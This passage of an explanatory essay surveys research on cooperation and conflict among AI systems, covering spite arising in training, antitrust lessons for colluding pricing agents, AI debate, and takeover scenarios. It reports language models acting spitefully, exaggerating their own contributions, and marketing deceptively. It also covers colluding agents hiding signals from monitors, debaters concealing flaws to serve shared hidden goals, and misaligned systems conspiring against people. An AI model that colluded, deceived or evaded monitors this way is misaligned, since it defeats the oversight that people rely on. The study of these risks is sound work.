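Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival may rate the badness of a terrible war at only 10, because the survivors could rebuild. Someone who cares about people alive today would count the deaths and rate it much worse. For the person focused on suffering, most of the benefit comes from a 0.05 percentage point change in the chance of the worst outcome. If that person thinks extinction would involve little suffering, they would also rate takeover as less bad, which makes the case for cooperation even stronger.

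But cooperative skills might make threats more common. If they raised the chance of a carried-out threat from 0.05 to 0.10 per cent, the first two effects would barely change, to −3.55 and +2.45, but the third would fall from +7.50 to −2.50. So for people concerned about s-risks, whether cooperation between AI systems is better depends heavily on how a particular skill affects threats.

The effect on people also depends on how the systems avoid fighting. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a method in which AI systems bargain as they otherwise would, but agree to honour the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. This could benefit both systems without either accepting the other's idea of a fair deal. Bystanders would avoid the destruction of a real war, but the winner would also avoid losses that people might have taken advantage of.

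DiGiovanni also considers whether systems that expect failed talks to be harmless would make higher demands, much as people with insurance may take more risks. He looks for rules that would prevent this, such as requiring a system to make the same demands whether or not the other side joins the scheme. If the rules fail, the systems may have more disputes, and people could suffer when a system that hasn't joined the scheme actually fights.

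### Spite and an appetite for risk

Some AI systems might fight even when a deal is available, because of what they want. Macé and colleagues call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate what others want as an end in itself. It may be spiteful toward everyone, toward a particular group, or only toward those it thinks have wronged it. An agent that punishes others only to deter them is not spiteful.

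A little spite can make peace much harder to negotiate. Suppose two systems dispute 100 units of resources, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each loses 20 units by fighting. War is then worth 30 units to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 30. Now suppose each system counts every unit the other receives as a loss of half a unit. Neither will accept less than about 43, so the range of shares both would accept narrows from 30–70 to about 43–57. If each counts the other's gain as a full unit of loss, they can agree only on an even split.

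Risk-seeking has a similar effect, because it makes a gamble on victory more attractive than a safe compromise. Clifton calls these traits conflict-prone preferences. He thinks an AI system is unlikely to have preferences so extreme that it would lose nothing from conflict, but milder versions would still make the other causes of conflict more dangerous.

Less spite would also make it easier for misaligned systems to agree on how to divide the world after a joint takeover, so someone focused on survival might hesitate to remove spite. But spite can harm people even when nobody is fighting. A system that enjoys others' suffering might inflict it after winning, and Macé and colleagues point out that spite could keep aligned systems from forming an alliance to deter misaligned ones.

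Developers might create spite by accident when they train AI systems against each other. Suppose an agent can either earn 3 points or give them up to make its rival lose 5. If developers reward each agent for its own points, the agent does better to take the 3 points. If they instead keep whichever agent has the higher score, it does better to hurt its rival, and after many rounds of this it may come to want its rivals to lose.

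AI systems might also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate when it does them no good. A desire for revenge probably helped to deter attacks during human evolution, but people often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence. Macé and colleagues suggest that the desire may have spread beyond the situations where it was useful, and something similar could happen in AI systems.

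Some language models already behave as if they were spiteful. In *neuralFOMO* (2025), eight models played games in which they allocated points to themselves and an opponent. In one exchange, Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to reduce its opponent's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 gave ethical reasons for their choices in some of the games, but consistently chose whatever put them furthest ahead of the opponent. A model's stated reasons are therefore a poor test for spite. But these games were only about points, and the models may have assumed they were supposed to win.

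*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) tested a similar reaction in conversation. Language models in high-stakes, zero-sum debates exaggerated their own contributions and attacked their peers, and the quality of the debates fell. This is evidence that a competitive setting can make models aggressive, but the models might behave well once the competition is over. To learn whether competition creates a lasting preference, researchers have to train models in competitive settings and then test them in other settings. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk had investigated whether training on games with a fixed total to divide makes models spiteful in general, but had not yet published its findings.

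### Shaping a goal early in training

Developers might be able to keep a system from being spiteful even if they fail to align it. Spite may be a much simpler trait than a full set of human values, and developers might be able to influence it before the system learns to hide its goals.

In the training scenario that Macé and colleagues imagine, a system first picks up rough motivations that happen to earn it reward, and some of these later settle into a lasting goal. By then the system understands that it is in training, so it behaves well in order to be deployed and pursue that goal. It now earns high rewards whatever its goal is, so the rewards do little to change that goal. Developers who want to prevent spite would have to act earlier, while the system's motivations are still forming.

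For this to work, developers would need to predict which motivations a training method produces and how those motivations will affect the final goal. Macé and colleagues are not confident that anyone can do this. Early training might also have little lasting influence. In that case, developers could still choose a final training objective that doesn't reward harming others, but this would help only if the system came to want something close to what that objective rewards.

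Many of the proposed measures would take developers little effort. They could select agents for their own scores rather than for outscoring other agents, and replace some zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. They could ask the people whose behaviour a system imitates not to retaliate needlessly. They could also search for situations that provoke a system into conflict and penalise it for behaving spitefully in them.

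These measures could backfire if they made an aligned system easier to exploit. Its opponents might offer it worse deals if they thought it was less willing to accept losses in a fight. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because opponents may not know how the system was trained or may already have committed to a strategy. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm. Developers would still need tests that distinguish spite from justified punishment, since a system that never punished anyone could not deter attacks.

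Some evidence suggests that training can change a model's character in broad ways. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research overview* describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave malicious advice or claimed that AI should enslave people, with misaligned answers in up to half of cases. Other researchers made such changes less likely by adding to the training examples an instruction that openly asked for the bad behaviour, then leaving it out during testing. But prompts similar to that instruction can still bring the behaviour back.

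These experiments make it more plausible that developers could influence malicious traits without specifying everything a model should value. They don't show that the influence would last in a much more capable system that was hiding its goals.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has since shifted its experiments towards the origins of malicious traits, including traits that could cause suffering without any conflict. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* favors indifferent misaligned systems over malicious ones, and cooperative systems over uncooperative ones. The first preference is easy to defend, but the case for the second depends on whom the systems cooperate with, because cooperating readily with people is very different from cooperating readily with other misaligned systems.

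### Backup plans for misaligned systems

In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), part of a series on research that could help people prepare for advanced AI, Lukas Finnveden considers who those partners might be. His backup plans are for a world in which people fail both to align powerful AI systems and to keep them out of power. He asks which misaligned systems people would then prefer, and wants them to have traits that benefit those they deal with, ideally without disadvantaging the systems much.

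People could be among those others. There may be a time when misaligned systems have escaped human control and have a real chance of taking over, but people can still fight back. Both sides might then prefer a deal to a war. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* presents a fairly hopeful view of such deals. It describes three types of barrier, and each could undermine some deals, but none rules out all of them.

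Finnveden also includes alien civilisations, some of which might share many human values, and other misaligned systems on Earth. He thinks the case for helping these other misaligned systems is weaker, though some might partly care about people or want some of the same things. His argument therefore supports making misaligned systems better partners for people much more than it supports making them better partners for each other.

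He also hopes that a misaligned system might spare people. The solar system holds a negligible share of the resources in the accessible universe, so a system could take everything else and still leave people enough for a good life. Even a slight concern for people might be enough to make it do so. A spiteful system could refuse no matter how little it had to give up, so someone who cares only about human survival also has a reason to prevent spite.

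Finnveden suggests studying how training data, prompts and training methods shape the personalities of language models, to find traits that developers can influence. It may be very hard to make a system accept correction from people but easier to prevent spite. As a last resort, developers could train several models in different ways, test them all and release the best one. He calls this a "hail-mary effort" because the models might recognise the tests and fake their answers.

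One trait he proposes is diminishing returns to resources, meaning that each extra unit is worth less to a system than the one before. Suppose a misaligned system has a 30 per cent chance of seizing all 100 units of some resource by force, and gets nothing if it fails. A system that values every unit equally will accept a peaceful offer of 30 or more. If the system values a share at the square root of its size, an offer of 9 is enough. If it values a share at the square of its size, it seeks risk, and people would have to offer about 55.

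A system that is content with a modest share has less reason to fight its rivals and also less reason to join them against people. Suppose a designer promises a second system half of the 100 units for its silence, and the plot has a 15 per cent chance of success. To persuade the second system to report the plot, people would have to guarantee it 7.5 units if it values every unit equally, but little more than 1 unit if its returns diminish as in the square-root example.

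## Why do human institutions forbid some cooperation, and can the same be done with AI?

Competition authorities reward conspirators for reporting each other, much as people might reward an AI system for exposing a plot. They do this because rivalry often protects outsiders, though the rivals would prefer to cooperate.

### What outsiders gain from rivalry

Suppose a town needs a new school roof and doesn't know what the work should cost. One builder could do it for $60,000 and another for $65,000, but both say it would cost $90,000. If they bid against each other openly, the second drops out at $65,000 and the first gets the job at about that price. The bidding gives the town information that neither builder would have volunteered, and it rewards the first builder for finding a cheaper method. If the builders secretly take turns winning contracts, the town pays $90,000. Competition law therefore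 forbids this arrangement, even though both builders would agree to it.

Exam rules protect outsiders in a similar way. Students who share answers all get better marks, but they have less reason to study, and a hospital that hires one of them as a doctor knows less about what she learned.

Courts use the rivalry between opposing lawyers to gather evidence. Each lawyer looks for facts that the other would leave out, so a judge who starts out knowing nothing about the case hears both sets of facts. The clients may settle, because the dispute is theirs to end, but their lawyers may not privately agree to go easy on each other.

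Investors and neighbours depend on an auditor having no reason to please the company it audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The result is encouraging for anyone in the position of Tirole's factory owner, although she couldn't recheck what she was told.

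James Madison applied the same idea to government in *Federalist No. 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed American constitution. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. Officials in each branch need both the means to resist the others, such as the president's veto, and a personal motive for doing so. Their motive is to keep their own power, and when they defend it against another branch, they also protect citizens who might never have noticed the attempt to take it.

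An institution can keep its power to check another after losing the motive to use it. Levinson and Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that Congress has much less reason to check a president when the same party controls both branches. An AI system that oversees another could likewise have all the powers it needs but no motive to use them.

### How leniency breaks up a cartel

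Under American policy, the first firm to confess to a cartel escapes criminal prosecution. To see how this changes the payoffs, suppose two firms have secretly fixed prices. Each expects another 30 in profit if both keep quiet, but the authorities have a 20 per cent chance of finding out anyway and fining each firm 100. Keeping quiet is therefore worth 30 − 20 = 10 to each. A confession by either firm ends the cartel and proves both guilty.

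Without leniency, a firm that confesses pays 100, so neither confesses. With leniency, the first to confess pays nothing and the other pays 100. If both try to confess first, each has an even chance of succeeding. The table gives the payoffs to one of the firms.

| | Other firm keeps quiet | Other firm confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps quiet** | 10 | −100 |
| **Firm confesses** | 0 | −50 |

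A firm that is sure its partner will keep quiet still does better by keeping quiet too, so this is not quite a Prisoner's Dilemma. But if the firm thinks its partner will confess with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* from keeping quiet and −50*q* from confessing, so confessing is better whenever *q* is above one sixth. Leniency therefore works largely by making the firms suspicious of each other.

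A reward for confessing can break up even a cartel whose members trust each other. If the first firm to confess also receives 20, a firm that confesses gets 20 when the other keeps quiet and −40 on average when both confess, so confessing is better whatever the other firm does.

In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for a long-running cartel. According to Idowu and colleagues, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel.

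The effect of leniency is hard to measure because nobody can count the cartels that remain secret. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, inferred it from the number of cartels discovered in the United States over 20 years. If leniency only made cartels easier to catch, discoveries should rise and stay high. If it also discouraged firms from forming them, discoveries should rise at first and later fall, as fewer cartels remained to be found. Miller found the second pattern, and estimated that leniency had raised the rate of detection by 62 per cent and lowered the rate at which cartels formed by 59 per cent. These figures depend on his model of how cartels behave, and the later fall could also have occurred because firms had learned to hide better.

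Laboratory results are more mixed. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues had people play sellers who could form cartels. Leniency led to fewer cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. Cartels collapsed routinely and prices fell only when the researchers paid people to report. Harrington and Chang also point out that leniency could increase the number of cartels if handling confessions leaves officials less time to look for unreported cartels.

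### Rent-setting software and the law

Pricing software may let competitors coordinate without making an agreement, which would leave them with nothing to confess. The best-known example is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. The American government sued the company in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025.

The Justice Department announced a settlement with RealPage in November 2025. RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend rents, and the company may train it on such data only once they are at least 12 months old. Old data are of little use to a cartel, which has to notice price cuts quickly to punish them. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon reported in *NC Judge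 OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Newsday. One critic quoted by Common Dreams objected that using public data to fix prices "is still price fixing".

The government goes further in its case against one of the landlords, Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 homes. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) says the complaint treats adopting and using the software as an agreement to align prices, since the landlords understood its likely effect. Under this theory, landlords can form an agreement without ever speaking to one another. The statement also says renters benefit from independent pricing because they visit several buildings and compare offers, and landlords who can't see each other's private figures are more likely to compete for them.

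The proposed judgment would let officials inspect the code of Willow Bridge's own pricing software. If the company used another firm's software, it would need a certificate that the software followed the rules on competitors' data, or it would have to accept a monitor. Because Willow Bridge settled, no court has ruled on the theory in its case. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* describes a growing split between two federal appeals courts over when shared pricing software breaks the law. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that 41 property companies have agreed to pay renters about $360 million while denying that they did anything illegal.

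Some states have written new rules. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) applies to software that collects rents or similar data from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends terms. A landlord breaks the law by knowingly or recklessly following those recommendations, even without an agreement with other landlords. The text doesn't require the data to be private, so it covers some of what the federal settlement doesn't restrict. The law took effect in December 2025, and Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) reports that several lawsuits are challenging the state's pricing laws.

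California's law applies to every kind of product. The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more parties, that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It is illegal to use one as part of a conspiracy, or to use one and coerce somebody else into adopting the price it recommends. People who sue over price-fixing also no longer have to begin by alleging facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently. New Jersey passed a ban on coordinated rent-setting in July 2026 that takes effect a year later, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New Jersey Enacts Algorithmic Rent-Setting Law*.

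These laws mainly cover shared software and data. Suppose two shops use different agents, and each agent learns from posted prices to punish the other's discounts, as the learning programs in Calvano's experiments did. The shops share no algorithm and have made no agreement, so California's new ban would probably not apply to them.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that this gap is no longer acceptable, because the law tolerates silent collusion on the grounds that people find it hard to sustain, and AI agents don't. Opponents reply that it would be unfair to forbid software from reacting to competitors' prices in ways that human managers are allowed to. Fairness to software is a weak reason to let customers pay more. But the evidence of collusion is best in markets with few sellers and public prices, so the case for a stricter rule is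 weaker elsewhere.

### Which tools work on AI agents

Idowu and colleagues review the methods that people use against collusion and propose versions for AI agents. They did not test the proposals, and some of the methods carry over to AI much better than others.

Fines can be applied to AI most easily when the agent is loyal to its owner. The owner of a pricing agent pays the fine and then has reason to choose an agent that competes, so the agent itself needs no legal standing or fear of losing money. A disloyal agent is harder to deal with, since its owner may be one of its victims. Fining her would encourage her to supervise the agent better but would do nothing to the agent itself.

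Penalties can also apply to the agent itself. Chica and colleagues (2024) trained pricing programs with a penalty for charging more than the market average, and collusion almost disappeared once the penalty was large. The penalty worked by lowering the scores the programs learned from, so they chose high prices less often. An agent that has finished learning may not react to a penalty at all.

For such agents, Idowu and colleagues suggest taking away tools or communication channels, or banning the agent from a market. But a developer can change one per cent of a banned model's parameters and bring it back under a new name. Bans on people are harder to evade because a person can't return as a slightly different copy. After an Australian cartel in waste processing, for example, a court barred two former chief executives from managing companies for five years. A ban on whoever operates the agent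 would therefore probably last longer than a ban on the agent.

Leniency depends on each conspirator expecting that the other might confess first, and copies of one model may have no reason to expect this. If two copies expect to make the same choice, they can either both keep quiet and get 10 each or both confess and get −50 each. They would keep quiet even with the reward of 20, since confessing together would still leave them with −40 each. The fine might not deter agents that a developer can easily reset, in which case a pair could take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect the reward. An agent could also file false reports against a competitor, or collude without anything in its reasoning that amounts to knowledge of the collusion.

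Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) in which a platform promises to make up a seller's lost revenue if the seller cuts its price and the others retaliate. Each seller can then undercut the cartel safely, so in theory prices fall at once and the platform never has to pay. The promise targets the fear of punishment that keeps prices high, so it doesn't require anyone to confess or the agents to know they are colluding. The platform would still have to distinguish retaliation from ordinary competition, or it could subsidise sellers whose rivals had just found a cheaper supplier.

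Monitoring should be easier with AI agents than with people, because a platform can record every message and price. But copies of one model often behave alike without coordinating, and a monitor looking for rare offences raises many false alarms. Suppose agents make a million deals a day, of which 100 are collusive. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags one per cent of the rest will report about 10,000 legitimate deals along with 90 collusive ones.

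Messages between colluding models may also look innocent. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) instead trained simple detectors on the internal activity of models that sat on committees, some with instructions to collude. They then tested the detectors on blackjack games in which players used hidden signals to share a count of the cards. For all four models they tested, the best detector ranked colluding games above honest ones at least 99 per cent of the time. A Claude model that read the transcripts caught only 11 of 20 colluding games, even after seeing examples from the detectors' training material.

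The detectors worked less well in settings where agents had started colluding without instructions, as pricing agents usually do. In one such setting, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a monitor that read the transcripts would have found almost no evidence of it. The detectors also need access to every agent's internals. A developer has that access for its own models, but competing companies would be reluctant to give it to a marketplace.

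Changing the rules of a market can make collusion difficult from the start. Sealed bids, for example, let a cartel member who breaks the agreement win before the others can respond. In an open auction, they would see the bid and could outbid it immediately. This approach carries over well to AI agents because it doesn't depend on who they are or what they fear. Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion, such as one-off decisions and limited communication, work similarly. Idowu and colleagues also suggest delaying information about competitors and bringing in new agents often.

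These measures also have drawbacks for people. If German petrol stations stopped publishing their prices, it would be harder for them to watch each other but also for drivers to find cheap fuel. AI agents that can't talk freely can't divide up work or report a conspiracy as easily, and they may find other ways to signal each other, such as the timing of their bids.

Auditors need some independence from those they audit. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team that trains an agent should not also decide what counts as collusion, and that outside auditors should also examine the agents. Public agencies rotate their inspectors to keep them from growing too close to an industry, and a developer could rotate its AI overseers for the same reason. But replacing one overseer with another copy of the same model would change very little. Making some audits random would help, because an agent that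 can predict an inspection can behave well only while it lasts.

### Debate between AI systems

Most of these tools try to stop AI systems from cooperating. Some safety methods make use of opposition between AI systems, as courts do with opposing lawyers. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems give different answers to a question, then take turns arguing before a human judge. Developers would reward whichever system convinces the judge.

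The judge may know much less than either debater. Suppose one debater says a 300-page bridge design is safe, and the other says it isn't, because a joint on page 212 carries too much weight. The first replies that a beam supports the joint, and the second says the drawing shows no beam there. The judge can settle the argument by looking at one drawing. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that honest argument wins.

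Irving and colleagues tried a toy version with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. Its accuracy was 59 per cent when the pixels were random and 89 per cent when debaters chose them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models argue about a story the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help.

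Debate seems to help most when debaters have information that the judge lacks. Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate with letting the judge answer alone and found mixed results on other kinds of question. A dishonest debater might also make an argument so long that its opponent knows it contains a mistake but can't find it.

Two debaters that care only about winning have no reason to cooperate, because one can win only if the other loses. The danger comes from goals outside the debate. Suppose the winner scores 1 and the loser −1, and both debaters secretly want people to approve the unsafe bridge. If the second debater hides the flaw, it loses a debate it would have won and gives up 2 points. It will do this if approval of the bridge is worth more than 2 points to it. Two copies that share a goal might both make that choice, and the debate would look ordinary to the judge. Other methods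 in which one AI system checks or tests another also depend on real opposition.

### What rivalry costs

Rivalry helps outsiders only if the rivals win by doing something that outsiders want. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests for *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages that faced more local competition were more likely to pass cars, and more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Drivers wanted a pass and could choose their garage, while the people who breathed the exhaust had no say. AI auditors could become lenient too if the companies they audit can choose among them.

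Hendrycks (2023) argued more broadly against competition in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Evolution by natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that they pass on their traits, and that some traits spread more than others. AI agents could meet all three conditions if companies keep copying and adapting the ones that do best. Hendrycks expects such competition to favour agents that deceive, seek power and put their own spread ahead of people's interests.

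Selection of this kind can work quickly even when nobody wants the result. Suppose one per cent of a market's agents cut corners and earn more by doing so, and each week companies therefore make 10 per cent more copies of them than of honest agents. The corner-cutters will be a majority in 49 weeks.

But developers can select deliberately for honesty, as dog breeders do for gentleness, if they can measure it. The argument is strongest where customers and companies see the profits but not how they were made.

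Some later experiments support part of it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences. When the models learned to sell more, sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent. In mock elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22 per cent more disinformation. The models had been instructed to be truthful in both cases. The audiences were also language models, and real customers might have punished lies more. A model with no competitors might also learn to lie if developers rewarded it for sales, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from competition. The language models that exaggerated and attacked their peers in high-stakes debates are a further warning, because a safety method based on debate needs good arguments.

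Governments often set a minimum standard and let firms compete above it. Builders, for example, compete on price but all have to follow the fire code. Without such a standard, AI developers might agree to test every agent before release, so that nobody gains by skipping the tests. A competition authority would have to tell that agreement apart from one to keep safety low.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. Agreements that raise safety and agreements that hold it back both fix a common level, and the authority has to judge whether the companies would have done more or less without the agreement.

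## Would advanced AI systems learn to cooperate whatever researchers do?

Anyone who tries to promote or prevent cooperation among AI systems assumes that people can influence how well the systems cooperate. Allan Dafoe, who led the 2020 agenda, has named an idea that would make much of this effort pointless. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, report it from their correspondence with him. According to the "Super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely capable at cooperating with other advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.)

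If the hypothesis is true, research on cooperation does little good or harm. A harmful project would matter less, but it would not become beneficial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project would do people 30 units of harm by teaching misaligned systems to bargain, but there is a 90 per cent chance that the systems would have learned just as soon without it. The expected harm is then only 3 units. In the same way, the expected good of a project that would otherwise do 10 units of good falls to 1.

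### How capable agents can still end up fighting

Clifton and his co-authors argue that advanced AI systems will keep fighting only if at least one of two conditions holds. The first is that fighting isn't harmful by the agents' own standards, so there is no outcome they would all prefer to it. This could be true if the agents were extremely spiteful, or if one of them would rather punish its opponent forever than accept anything but its preferred terms. The second is that systems able to start a mutually harmful fight are not also able to avoid one. Several obstacles could make this true even of very intelligent systems.

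The first is private information. Suppose systems A and B dispute 100 units of resources. If they fight, the winner takes all 100, but each side loses 10 in the fighting. A doesn't know whether B is weak, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, or strong, with a 60 per cent chance. A weak B expects 10 from a fight and a strong B expects 50, and each accepts any offer of at least that much. A could offer 50, which guarantees peace and leaves A with 50. If A offers 10 instead, it keeps 90 when B is weak but has to fight when B is strong, which leaves A with 30 on average. If A thinks there is a one in three chance that B is strong, the low offer is worth 70 on average, compared with 50 for the high offer, so A makes the low offer and risks a fight.

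A strong opponent could prevent a war by proving its strength, but the proof might reveal a secret technology. Clifton suggests that AI systems could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and pass on only the information needed for a deal. Countries can't do this, which is a good reason to expect advanced AI systems to settle some disputes that countries would fight over.

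Agents may also be unable to make binding promises. Suppose the two systems have equal chances of winning today, but both know that the second will have an 80 per cent chance next year. The first expects 40 from fighting now. Next year the second will expect 70 from a fight, so it will leave the first at most 30. The first therefore attacks now, although both would be better off if the second could bind itself to hand over 45 next year. A joint successor that carries out their treaty, like the merged systems Dai proposed, would solve this problem if they could build one in time.

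DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, agree that AI systems could overcome some well-studied causes of conflict with tools such as conditional commitments. But they warn that conflict can have other causes. Two agents that know everything about each other and can promise anything still have to agree on one of many possible deals.

Stefan Torges of the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could have failed to resolve the Cuban missile crisis. Suppose one side accepts only the deal with the largest total benefit and the other accepts only the most equal one. Any rule for choosing between these deals favours one side, so they must bargain over the rule, and then over how to choose the rule. As a partial remedy, Clifton suggests that agents commit in advance to a series of fallback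 procedures in case their demands clash. Torges accepts that reasonable systems might settle the matter by discussion, but thinks training may not produce such systems.

The danger is greatest when companies develop their systems separately, because each system learns to agree with the partners it meets in training. Torges compares this to people growing up in different cultures. He cites experiments in which one player offers another a share of a sum of money. Average offers were usually between 42 and 48 per cent among Western university students, but ranged from 25 to 57 per cent across 15 small-scale societies. Today's AI models may differ less than these players did, because they learn from much of the same text. But Torges notes that even identical training methods can produce systems that bargain in incompatible ways, because of random differences at the start of training.

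Finally, systems may need cooperative technology before it is practical for them to develop it. A system that stops to redesign itself so that others can inspect it may fall behind a rival that doesn't stop. Systems might also be able to start a destructive war well before they can examine an opponent's inner workings. Clifton thinks these problems are most likely early on, when several powerful systems are still developing. He adds that some may never go away, since the only way to learn how willing a very complex opponent is to fight might be to run simulations of it that take a lot of computing power.

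The same obstacles would make it harder for misaligned systems to join forces against people. Anyone who doubts Dafoe's hypothesis should therefore expect more wars between AI systems but also weaker conspiracies. Research that removes the obstacles could make the wars less likely and the conspiracies stronger.

### Could aligned AI do the work itself?

In March 2021, Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, a post that develops the story he had told with Krueger about autonomous companies that squeeze people out of the economy. He used the story to argue for more research on how groups of AI systems and their owners can bargain.

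One commenter replied that people with aligned AI could ask it to design cooperative AI, even if it was not very cooperative itself. Uncooperative systems would also have reason to change themselves if they saw even a small chance that their peers would do the same.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows when AI systems would learn to cooperate whatever researchers do. Suppose a system can change itself to cooperate only with others that have made the same change. If the other player hasn't changed, the system still gets 1, so it loses nothing. If the other player has changed, the system gets 3 instead of 1. When the other player changes with probability *q*, changing therefore raises the system's average payoff by 2*q*, which is a gain whenever *q* is above zero. But if the time lost to the redesign lowers the payoff by half a unit, changing is worthwhile only when *q* is above one quarter. Each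 system might then wait for the others, and none would change. The argument also assumes that systems can tell who has changed.

Critch's reply describes how companies might fail to use aligned AI in this way. At first, a company's board regularly reviews its automated chief executive's decisions. These reviews slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them, even after the system warns that its decisions will serve the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but nobody arranges an agreement. The companies gradually move away from what people want through choices that their boards approved.

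Several commenters asked why the automated executives wouldn't propose the agreement themselves. One argued that honest AI advisers would tell the leaders of the major powers that they were about to die, and that a handful of governments could force everyone to slow down. Paul Christiano objected that a system which keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board really wants is misaligned, and that Critch's story is therefore mainly an argument for work on alignment.

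Christiano also doubted that companies would gain much by neglecting people. In his example, most of the economy saves 99 per cent of its income while one group saves 95 per cent. He estimated that the group's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the share falls by just under a third. Critch agreed that supporting people costs little in the long run, but he thought companies that ignored human values would have a larger advantage early on.

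They also disagreed about where an extra researcher could do more good. Critch expected large technology companies to work hard on making their systems do what they want, which would leave bargaining neglected. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment at the time, and that companies might be content with systems that only appeared to serve them. Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that competing groups would give up control until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single system. He did not derive these personal estimates from a model.

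By the end, they agreed that progress on either problem would help. But Christiano still wanted an example showing why American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate more easily than their countries would. A manufacturer that gave its methods to foreign rivals would lose business, so competition should discourage sharing. Critch suggested that two companies might charge each other lower prices when both gained from it, but this doesn't explain why the deal would harm their owners. Christiano's case is stronger here, though it depends on people having systems aligned well enough to warn them.

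The commenter's plan also works only if those systems are good at bargaining before people rely on them. Another commenter imagined leaders who hand military decisions to systems that try to serve them but bargain poorly. The systems make hair-trigger commitments and start a war too fast for anyone to stop it. A critic replied that systems powerful enough to be given such authority should be able to forecast the danger. That seems likely, but leaders might trust a system with bargaining just because it was better than they were at other things.

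The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) argues that aligned assistants could plausibly do technical research much faster than people can now, so researchers should leave them the questions that can wait. It recommends working now on decisions that would be hard to undo, such as a commitment that an early assistant makes before anyone has thought carefully about how it should bargain.

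### What companies will pay for

Companies may also teach AI agents to cooperate without help from charities or universities. *Mixed Motive Settings*, another unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, says that commercial incentives are more likely to drive progress where agents share objectives. This is one reason the foundation focuses on agents whose interests partly conflict.

Suppose a delivery company is considering two projects that each cost 5 units. The first would help its own AI agents divide up their work, saving the company 20. The second would get its agents to agree with rivals' agents to avoid streets near schools at busy times, which is worth 40 to residents but only 1 to the company. The company will pay only for the first. A charity that funded the first project would probably just save the company the 5 units, while funding the second would produce benefits that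 nobody else was willing to pay for.

Deals between different companies' agents fall somewhere in between. Both companies gain if their agents can trade reliably, so they have reason to pay for shared protocols and better bargaining. They have much less reason to check how their deals affect anyone else. A cartel would profit from agents that collude well, unless the authorities were likely to catch it. Companies will pay to restrain their agents when the people this protects are their customers or can sue them, but a tenant on a shared blacklist may not know whom to sue.

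The foundation also sees clear financial incentives to build agents that are strategic and hard to exploit. In its unit, it assigns Anthropic's account of Claude running a small shop in the company's office and asks students how Claude would behave if researchers trained it to do the job better. Claude would probably bargain harder. Commercial training could therefore make agents better at reaching deals but less generous in the deals they reach.

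### Do more capable models cooperate more?

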